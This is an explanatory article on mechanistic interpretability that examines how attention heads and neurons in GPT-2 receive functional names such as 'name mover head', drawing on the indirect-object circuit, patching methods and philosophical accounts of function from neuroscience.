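# Task roles and intrinsic functions of attention heads and neurons

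## How attention heads and neurons get functional names

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and neurons, which transform information in place. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts well, without engineers assigning a function to any head or neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers neural networks, then try to work out what these parts do.

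Once researchers have worked out what a component such as an attention head or neuron does, they usually give it a functional label, such as "induction head" or "name mover head". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. Functional labels come from the describing step, and other researchers can adopt them before anyone has done much checking.

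### What a head and a neuron compute

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing and holds only the running sum of what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities.

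Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. At position $i$, an attention head adds

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to 1, and they set how much the head takes from each position up to and including its own. The matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms what the head takes. The weights themselves come from a second matrix:

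$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension. The vector at the reading position supplies a "query", each candidate position supplies a "key", and a good match produces a high weight. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head built on $W_{QK}$ the QK circuit and the part built on $W_{OV}$ the OV circuit. QK decides where the head reads, and OV decides what it writes after reading there. The two are separate pieces of machinery, so a full description of a head has to cover both.

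A neuron is simpler. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as

$$n\, w_{\text{out}}, \qquad n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ is the pattern the neuron responds to, $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $n$ is a single number, the neuron's activation. The direction $w_{\text{out}}$ never changes. A neuron can therefore add more or less of one fixed vector at its own position, while a head can write many different vectors depending on what it finds elsewhere in the text. Neurons sit in the feed-forward (or MLP) part of each layer.

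### Early names: where a head looks

The first functional labels for heads came from looking at attention weights, which are easy to plot. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoders of transformers trained to translate from English. They labelled a head "positional" if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the token just before or just after. They labelled a head "syntactic" if it picked out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always guessed the most common distance. They also found a first-layer head that pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

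They also pruned heads to see which ones were needed for translation. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by only 0.15 points, and the positional and syntactic heads were pruned last. This is good evidence that the labelled heads mattered. It doesn't test whether the labels describe a head's whole computation, because an attention pattern shows only the QK half of a head. A positional head could copy the neighbouring word, delete it or compute something from it, all with the same attention pattern.

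Another problem with attention patterns was that very different ones could produce the same predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments from 2019 that found this by replacing a model's attention weights. Researchers then began to change heads and measure the effect.

### Tools for measuring a contribution

Direct logit attribution requires the least compute of these tools and does not change the model. Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one component's output by the output matrix's column for a given token to find how much the component added to that token's logit. This measures only the component's direct effect on the logit, so a head that matters because later heads use its output may score close to zero.

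Ablation means removing a component's output and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on the component's usual average output, so some of the damage may come from putting the model in a state it never normally enters. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. A drop in performance shows that the model depended on the component for the behaviour, but not what the component computed. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still normally contribute to the behaviour, because other components may compensate for its removal.

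Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. In "noising", the researcher inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. In "denoising", the researcher inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. The two can give different results when a behaviour needs both components A and B, because noising either one breaks the behaviour but denoising only one does not restore it. Both directions trace only the difference between the two prompts. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will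 find the components that handle the leader's identity but miss those that register that the answer is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result does not establish what happens on prompts outside the distribution the researcher used.

Path patching narrows the intervention to one route through the model. To test whether head A acts on the output directly or through head B, a researcher reruns the original prompt with A's output taken from an altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Any change that reaches the chosen receiver, such as the logits or B's query, therefore hasn't passed through another head. A final run gives the receiver that changed input and recomputes everything after it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalise the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They note that it finds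 which parts matter for a behaviour but not what those parts compute, and that the dataset is part of the definition of the behaviour.

### Naming the heads of the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these tools to produce the best-known set of head names. Their model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and their task was indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads carries out roughly this procedure. ("Circuit" here means a subset of components that produces a behaviour, a wider sense than in "QK circuit".)

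They generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and "Mary" had the higher logit on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The metric has advantages, but it compares only two tokens from the whole vocabulary. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so the model often gave substantial probability to words that the metric ignores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%, well below 99.3%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can't detect a component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that signals that a name should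 come next. The logit difference can also rise when a patch damages the model generally and so lowers the logit of a wrong answer that the model had favoured.

**Name movers.** Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting by path-patching each head's direct route to the logits with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). At the final position, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The more one of them attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that position, and checked whether the name was among the five highest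 logits. It was in more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head.

This evidence is much stronger than an attention plot, since it covers what the heads read, what they write and whether the output depends on it. The check on the OV circuit also comes closest to supporting a claim about the head itself. But it used names as inputs and simulated perfect attention to a name, so it doesn't show where these heads attend in text without names, or what they do with the tokens they attend to there.

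A later result shows why the causal step was worth the trouble. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, picked out the five heads in another model, Pythia 1B, whose attention looked most like a name mover's. Mean-ablating them raised accuracy on IOI by 7 percentage points. Yet removing them together with heads that had the inhibition pattern cost 53 points, against 33 for the inhibition-pattern heads alone, so they weren't irrelevant either. (Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, is hard to square with the 99.3% of Wang and colleagues, though the Pythia result doesn't depend on it.)

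**Negative name movers.** Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. Both heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. They passed the copying check on 98% of samples when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Later work on ordinary text refined this guess.

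**Inhibition heads.** Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. When they patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", which is why the four are called "S-Inhibition heads" (S for subject).

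To see what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences with a different repeated name, or with the positions of the two names swapped. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 when the information about position is original and −1 when inverted, and let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1, 0 or −1 when the information about the name's identity is original, random or inverted. The logit difference then comes to roughly

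$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

So the inhibition heads mainly signal which position to avoid and, to a lesser degree, which name to avoid. Both signals act through the name movers, so the label describes the heads' effect when name movers are present to receive the signals. Wang and colleagues said that they did not understand why the inhibition heads attend where they do.

**Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.** Path patching into the inhibition heads' values (the vectors that the OV circuit works on) traced the pointer to heads active at the second "John". Some of these, the duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". Others attend to the token just after it, as induction heads are known to do. On text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. It relies on a previous token head, which has marked B as "the token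 after A".

Wang and colleagues tested these three classes outside the IOI templates, on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Most of the heads behaved as their names suggest. One exception was head 0.10, which looked like an imprecise duplicate token head on IOI prompts but failed the random-token test. In a sample of web text, it attended mostly to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to an earlier occurrence.

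The induction heads in the IOI circuit passed the usual tests on random tokens, but in the circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John" and not as a prediction of the next token. Their established name was correct but didn't describe their contribution to this task. The standard account of induction is also incomplete for ordinary next-token prediction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested its minimal version in a two-layer model running on web text, using a scale where 0% is as bad as assuming that the induction heads do nothing and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The minimal version scored 28.2%, and a version with more paths scored 48.6%.

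**Backup name movers.** To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They picked the eight strongest unlabeled heads, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. The name describes what these heads do after the knockout. Before it, they had little in common. Four resembled weak name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two followed the subject.

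| Class | Heads | Contribution on IOI prompts | Evidence from random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the attended name to the output | Most raise the logit of the correct next token |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the attended name | Lower that logit |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer name movers away from the subject | None reported |
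| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal where the repeated name first stood | 0.1 and 3.0 pass, 0.10 fails |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route | 5.5 and 6.9 pass |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" | Both pass |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace ablated name movers | Most raise the logit of the correct next token |

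### How firmly the names are attached

The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated, an impressive figure for the task as defined. But the averages came from sentences with the same templates and three random names, so an ablated head still supplied its average output for that kind of sentence, including any signal that a name belongs in the final slot. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit includes no neurons, although the model needs them for this task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every feed-forward layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

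The method also affects which heads researchers notice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried to recover the circuit with plain activation patching and an automatic threshold. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of swapping a name, head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection. The boundaries between classes of heads therefore depend partly on the researcher's judgement.

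A small change to the prompts can make heads behave in ways the original analysis did not cover. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. The inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium, which reused much of it on a second task.

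The names have spread more widely than either result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 lists the IOI circuit's heads and roles like textbook facts. In that answer, the inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit at the final position. But Wang and colleagues measured a shift in where the name movers attend, on templated sentences, and the short name leaves out both details.

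Does a name like "name mover head" describe what the head computes on any input, or only what it contributed to the task researchers studied? What would they have to measure before using the name for all kinds of text?

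## What a component's function could mean

A researcher who calls head 9.6 of GPT-2 small a "name mover head" could mean that it copies names to the output when the model completes indirect-object sentences. They could also mean that the head mostly copies names in ordinary text, or that it applies a copying rule to any input. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a head when the others are not.

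### Three claims in one label

A component's task role is what it contributes to one chosen behaviour, measured on chosen prompts with a chosen metric. Its typical behaviour is what it does most of the time over the full distribution of text in the model's training data. Its intrinsic operation is the rule by which it turns its inputs into its output, which can be stated without mentioning a task. Claims about these three differ in scope, the range of inputs over which they should hold.

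For example, suppose an attention head always adds 2 to the logit of whichever token it attends to. Without this head, the model gives the right answer a logit of 5 and a distractor (a plausible wrong answer) a logit of 4.

| Token the head attends to | Answer and distractor without the head | With the head | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 5 and 4 | 7 and 4 | +2 |
| The distractor | 5 and 4 | 5 and 6 | −2 |
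| Some other token | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 0 |

If the head attends to the answer, the answer becomes about 20 times as probable as the distractor. If it attends to the distractor, the distractor becomes 2.7 times as probable as the answer, and the model fails a prompt it would otherwise have got right. A researcher who used only the first kind of prompt might call this an "answer-boosting head", while one who used only the second might call it an "answer-suppressing head". Both would be right about the task role, but the head performs the same operation in both cases.

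Averages make this worse. If the head attends to the answer on a fraction $p$ of the prompts and to the distractor on the rest, its average contribution to the logit difference is

$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the head seems to help by 1.6 on average, but with $p = 0.5$ it seems to do nothing, although it moves a logit by 2 on every prompt. The researcher chooses the mix of prompts, so the measured role can change without any change to the head.

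Typical behaviour could be different again. In ordinary text, the head might attend to the first token of the document 80% of the time, to the correct next token 15% of the time and to a distractor 5% of the time. Someone who looked only at ordinary text would then describe the head as mostly boosting a token that rarely comes next.

The rule "adds 2 to the attended token" describes only the OV half of the head. Predicting which row of the table applies to a given prompt also requires the QK half. For a real head, the full operation is the attention formula with that head's own $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ filled in. This description is true on every input, but it is just a large set of numbers. An intrinsic label is useful only if it is short, fits those particular matrices, and wouldn't fit most others. Philosophers of neuroscience faced a similar difficulty with brain regions.

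### Function as a contribution to a capacity

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a component's function helps to explain how a larger system manages to do something. He rejected the common view that stating an organ's function explains why the organ exists. Under his definition, a part $x$ functions as a $\phi$-er in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to $\psi$, if $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$ and if $A$ adequately explains the capacity to $\psi$ partly by appealing to $x$'s ability to $\phi$ in $s$.

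One of Cummins's examples is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function for another.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of the indirect-object circuit fits this definition well. The system is GPT-2 small, and the capacity is completing the sentence with "Mary". The analysis is the procedure of finding the names and dropping the repeated one, and a name mover's capability is copying the name it attends to. On this account, labels from different tasks never contradict each other, because each is relative to its own analysis.

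People usually don't say what a function is relative to. Cummins observes that "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without context only because everyone has the circulation of the blood in mind, while "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because nobody is using the noise to explain anything. Readers have no such shared background for attention heads, so when a head's name leaves out "on IOI prompts", they can't fill it in.

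Cummins also argues against equating function with necessity. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even if their healthy right kidney could do this alone. Similarly, other heads can replace the name movers, but this isn't evidence that the name movers weren't copying names.

Cummins's definition doesn't specify a scope, so a label can be correct relative to the IOI analysis and imply very little about other text. It implies something because Cummins treats a capability as a disposition, a regularity in what something would do if certain events occurred. "Copies the name it attends to" is therefore a claim about what the head would do if it attended to a name, and a researcher can test that claim outside the original prompts.

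### Task-bound functions

Neuroscientists agree that the brain has no "tennis forehand area", but they agree much less about why. In *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, Rathkopf (2013) argues that it has none because a forehand is a behavioural task, and no brain area has a behavioural task as its main function. Rathkopf calls a function "task-bound" if researchers ascribe it to an anatomically defined area and its description refers essentially to an experimental task, in which researchers manipulate particular features of the environment.

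The anatomical condition excludes statements that are true by definition, including statements about attention heads. If a researcher defines an induction head as any head that continues repeated sequences, then "induction heads continue repeated sequences" is true by definition. "Head 9.6 is a name mover" is a discovery, because "9.6" identifies the head only by its place in the network.

Rathkopf's main example is the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. By 1984 one specialist could list 20 theories of what it does, and each new kind of experiment tended to produce its own theory. Experiments in which rats had to remember the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water suggested that the hippocampus stores spatial maps. Tasks with paired odours suggested that it draws inferences, and experiments in which rats failed to freeze when in danger suggested that it inhibits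 behaviour.

Rathkopf accepts that task-bound hypotheses help researchers find the mechanism behind a known ability, but objects to using them to explain why a structure is built as it is, the way learning the purpose of an old olive pitter explains its ring, lever and x-shaped blade. If the hippocampus has a single function, these hypotheses contradict one another, and each is too narrow to be the one true hypothesis. If it has many functions, the list has no principled end, because an experimenter can always invent another task, and an open-ended list explains very little about why the structure has its shape.

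A more abstract description of a function can cover more tasks, but it may be too general to explain a particular structure. "Sequence prediction" would cover many of the hippocampal tasks, but some researchers ascribe virtually the same function to the whole brain, so it can't explain what is peculiar to the hippocampus. Similarly, "it supports the immune system" is true of every antibody, so it can't explain why a particular antibody has the shape it does. Rathkopf concludes that a good functional description has to hold across tasks, and across broader domains such as attention and language, while still distinguishing one structure from another.

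Most of this carries over to transformers. The structure to explain is a head's weight matrices, which training shaped on every kind of text in the corpus, so the head's contribution to sentences about Mary and John can't explain them by itself. Abstract descriptions also fail in the same way, because "moves information between positions" is true of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

The argument about the endless list applies less well to language models. Researchers can invent new prompts forever, but they can also sample a model's training corpus and count how often a head does each thing. They can't randomly sample everything a hippocampus has ever been used for. Typical behaviour is therefore much better defined for a language model than for a brain, although a count over the corpus doesn't show what the head does on text unlike anything in it.

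### A microprocessor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand completely, the chip in the Atari Video Game System. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors, and they treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

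"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. By the logic of a lesion study, a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

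Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as part of binary addition, and one game happens to need an operation that the other two can start without. The lesion result correctly identifies the transistor's task role, but it is wrong as an account of what the transistor does. It also gives no reason to expect that a fourth game could start without the transistor.

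The study shows that a part can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. It doesn't show that attention heads are as unspecialised as transistors. The chip's transistors are all of one physical type, and the chip is designed to run any program. Each head has its own learned weights, and training on text full of names could produce a head that specialises in names. Whether a particular head has specialised has to be tested, and ablation on one task isn't enough to settle it.

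### Does a part's function change with context?

Some philosophers, called invariantists, hold that a brain part has the same function in every context. In Michael Anderson's 2010 version, a circuit's function is the single, fairly simple contribution it makes to every larger system that uses it. An attention head's intrinsic operation would be close to this. Contextualists hold that the function changes with the context.

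In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston defends contextualism, arguing that context can change which function a part of a complex system performs. Burnston argues that researchers can still divide such a system into functioning parts if they do so separately for each context. The opposing view, which Burnston calls atomism, holds that researchers can specify a part's function with limited reference to the system around it, and should then explain the system from those functions. An atomist can accept that a part needs certain background conditions to work at all, but not that those conditions change which function it performs.

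Much of the dispute concerns MT, a visual area in the primate brain. Researchers long described it as an area for motion, since its neurons respond to particular directions and speeds. The neurons also respond to depth. *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (Burnston, 2016) reports that researchers noticed signs of this early on but mentioned them only in footnotes and asides. Splitting MT into a motion part and a depth part doesn't resolve the dispute, because the same neurons respond to both.

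Burnston calls the hope that a single computation underlies both jobs "computational absolutism" and gives two arguments against it. First, modellers of MT have produced many models of different aspects of the area, but no single model that covers them all. Even a model that its makers presented as a generalisation left out depth, because they fitted it to responses to films without depth cues. Second, a very general model, taken alone, neither explains nor predicts what MT does in a particular context. Burnston adds that this would remain true even if everyone agreed on one computation for the whole brain, and applies Rathkopf's complaint about over-abstract functions to Rathkopf's own computational proposal.

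Invariantists can reply that MT always has the same dispositions, to signal motion and to signal depth, and that context only determines which of them it exercises. Burnston answers that this misses the purpose of assigning functions. Researchers want to know what MT contributes to perception, and that contribution varies with context.

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, takes a middle position by separating a part's competence, which is its capacity to perform a function, from its performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Visual area MT keeps its capacity to signal motion when a monkey looks at a still picture. Barack agrees with the contextualists that nobody can say which function MT is performing without mentioning its inputs, but argues that researchers can often ascribe the competence without mentioning them. Scientific explanations generalise over many occasions,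 so they need a notion of function that still applies when the part is doing something else. Barack also allows that some changes, such as those in the surrounding network, alter the competence itself.

The middle position fits a trained transformer better than either extreme. The model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so a head's competence in Barack's sense is fixed too, but what it performs depends on the text. When Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads, the name movers attended to the wrong name, but they could still copy. Further training, however, can change the head's weights or what earlier layers supply to it.

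Burnston's first argument mostly doesn't apply to attention heads, because every head has one exact formula by construction, whereas modellers of MT have to guess its computation from recordings. The second argument applies in full, because we can't tell from the formula alone whether the invented head helps or hurts on a given prompt. We also need to know what the prompt contains and where the head attends.

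Barack's view also inherits the problem of deciding which capacities count as functions. A head produces some output for every possible input, including strings of nonsense, so in a loose sense it has endless capacities. Barack separates functions from other capacities by appeal to evolution, development, learning and control. For a head, the obvious counterpart is training, so a capacity would count as a function if the head has it because it lowered the model's prediction error. That is reasonable in principle, but establishing it takes evidence from the training data, so even this version of an intrinsic function depends on the distribution.

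### What exact weights leave open

Exact access to the weights removes a lot of the uncertainty that neuroscientists face, but it isn't enough to understand a model. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of a chip and could simulate it perfectly, yet they found that standard analyses of the wiring fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

A head's matrices act on residual-stream vectors whose meaning depends on the rest of the model. Even the copying test for name movers used name vectors and an output matrix from outside the head. With different earlier layers, the same head matrices could do something unrelated. A description like "copies names" therefore describes what a head does within its particular model, which is a weaker intrinsic claim than atomism requires.

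A single attention score also doesn't determine how much attention a token receives, because the head divides a fixed total among all the tokens it can attend to. Suppose that from some position a head gives "the" a score of 0, "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 10. In a text that contains only "the" and "cat", the head puts 99.3% of its attention on "cat". If "dog" appears as well, the share for "cat" falls to 0.7%, even though its score is still 5.

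In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on languages of correctly nested brackets. They proved a theorem which implies that interpretations based only on local parts of a model, such as single weight matrices or attention patterns, may be unreliable. The setting is artificial, and the result doesn't rule out reliable descriptions of particular heads, but it is a reason not to treat a description as settled when it is based on one head's weights alone.

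### Global and on-distribution stories

Christopher Olah, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared attention scores to protein binding affinities during an early 2023 exchange on interpretability forums about competition between tokens. A binding affinity measures how readily one protein attaches to another. In this analogy, a "global story" about a set of proteins is a table of their affinities, plus the rule that the stronger binder wins. An "on-distribution story" is a table of which proteins block which others in practice.

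In the cat and dog example, the global story is the list of scores 0, 5 and 10 plus the softmax. If nearly every text in the sample contains a dog, the on-distribution story might be "attends to 'dog'". Anyone who has the global story and knows which words occur together can work out the on-distribution story, but not the reverse, because a sample full of dogs doesn't show what the head would do with a cat alone. Olah prefers global stories for this reason. Olah wants to find out whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those already examined, and is more worried by an explanation that works on a narrow range of inputs and fails elsewhere than by a global one with gaps.

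Olah supports this with an experience from the early days of the AI company Anthropic. Olah had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions, and quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. These explanations failed when Olah went back to the full training distribution, because the components were doing other things there, which were often their main activity.

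This is an anecdote about what Olah calls a very casual investigation. Olah's comments name no model, list no components and give no counts, so nobody can check how badly the explanations failed. It still establishes that a tidy task role can coexist with a different typical behaviour, and that a researcher who stays on the task gets no warning. It can't establish how common this is. Olah certainly doesn't think that every label fails, and judges that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, on the basis of informally looking at many random examples of text. (Olah also separates a component that does several things from one whose single function somebody has described badly.)

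### The case for narrow distributions

Narrow prompts make a mechanism easier to find. Rathkopf points out that the more contexts a hypothesis about a mechanism has to cover, the more other processes can interfere with the test, so researchers keep the range of contexts small. Jonas and Kording similarly note that their lesions might have been much more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation at every step. A video game is a bad probe partly because it uses so many operations at once. The IOI templates are quite a good probe by that standard, since they hold nearly everything constant except the names.

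Distinguishing purposeful behaviour from accidental behaviour also requires a distribution. Elhage and colleagues found that small attention-only models contain rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C", and that some of these rules look like bugs. Olah accepts that an impartial account of the mechanism has to list the bugs alongside the useful rules, and that telling them apart requires reference to the training data or to some task. Leaving out the bugs can give a simpler explanation, but one that fails on other text.

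Some questions are about narrow behaviour. If someone wants to know why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in one sort of sentence, an attention head's task role is a large part of the answer, and what the head does in Python code may be irrelevant. The same label can mislead when someone uses it to answer a question about other text.

Another participant in the exchange suggested that the standard account of induction heads also describes their behavior on only one distribution, though a far larger one than IOI, because those heads do other things elsewhere. Olah moderately disagreed, but the suggestion is useful because it makes narrowness a matter of degree. A label that covers a tenth of ordinary text is much more useful than one that covers 15 templates, even though both are incomplete.

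Olah also considered training a small model on the narrow task alone, and leaned towards this over studying a large model on narrow prompts. The task is then the small model's full training distribution, so a label that fits a component on the task fits it on everything the model was trained to do. The drawback is that nobody knows how closely the small model resembles a real one. In a large language model, components that look simple on one task may overlap with many other mechanisms that the task's prompts never activate, and researchers can discover this only by studying the same components on other tasks and ordinary text.

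## Heads shared between tasks and between versions of one task

The name given to a head is better supported if the head does the same thing on a task that wasn't used to choose the name. Merullo and colleagues looked for such heads by comparing IOI with a second task, Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. Each prompt starts with a worked example, which is enough to make the model always answer with a colour.

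"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small did badly on Colored Objects. It first found the IOI circuit again in the larger model, with all its classes of head, and then traced the Colored Objects circuit by the same path-patching method.

### The same heads for names and colours

The two circuits are most alike at the beginning and the end.

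| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads, at the second "John" | Mostly the same heads, at the second "pencil" |
| Guide the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from "John" | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 signal that the question is about the pencil |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 copy a name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |
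| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Almost no contribution |

The name "mover head" fits on both tasks, because the more these heads attended to a word, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of that word's logit. However, their importance differed between the tasks. Head 15.14 was the most important mover for colours, while head 18.5 mattered much more for names.

Content gatherer heads attend from the final position of the prompt to the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.9%.

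The inhibition heads are not in the Colored Objects circuit, but they are still active on the task. On IOI they attend to a repeated name. On Colored Objects they attend to the listed colours and to the answer in the worked example, even though these colours are not repeated. They attend to right and wrong colours alike, so their signal doesn't help the mover heads favour the right one. Patching the inhibition heads raises the logit difference by 1–3%, so they are slightly harmful on this task.

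The negative mover head, 19.1, changed more. On IOI it attended to the second "John" and lowered that name's logit, which made it the most important head for the logit difference. On Colored Objects it put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colours. The negative movers in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit on IOI, so heads with the same label have opposite task roles in the two models.

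### Telling four heads where to look

GPT-2 Medium always picks one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only about half the time. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that a proper inhibition signal would help. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to each split their attention at the final position equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

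The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the experimenters used the right answer to produce it. They had to know which of the three colours was right in order to direct the heads at the other two. Any head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as the negative mover did, would raise accuracy under these conditions.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they act mainly through other heads. The change produced the pattern that the IOI analysis predicts. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads left unchanged, those with a larger direct effect on the answer beforehand also tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.69).

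So there is good evidence that the OV half of these heads still makes the mover heads attend less to an option when the options are colours instead of names. The experiment can't show that the QK half picks the right place to read, because the experimenters supplied the attention pattern, and without it the heads had attended to the wrong places. In Colored Objects, "inhibition head" therefore describes the effect a head has if it attends to an option, not what it normally does. A useful control would be to force the same attention on heads outside the circuit, to see how specific the effect is to these four.

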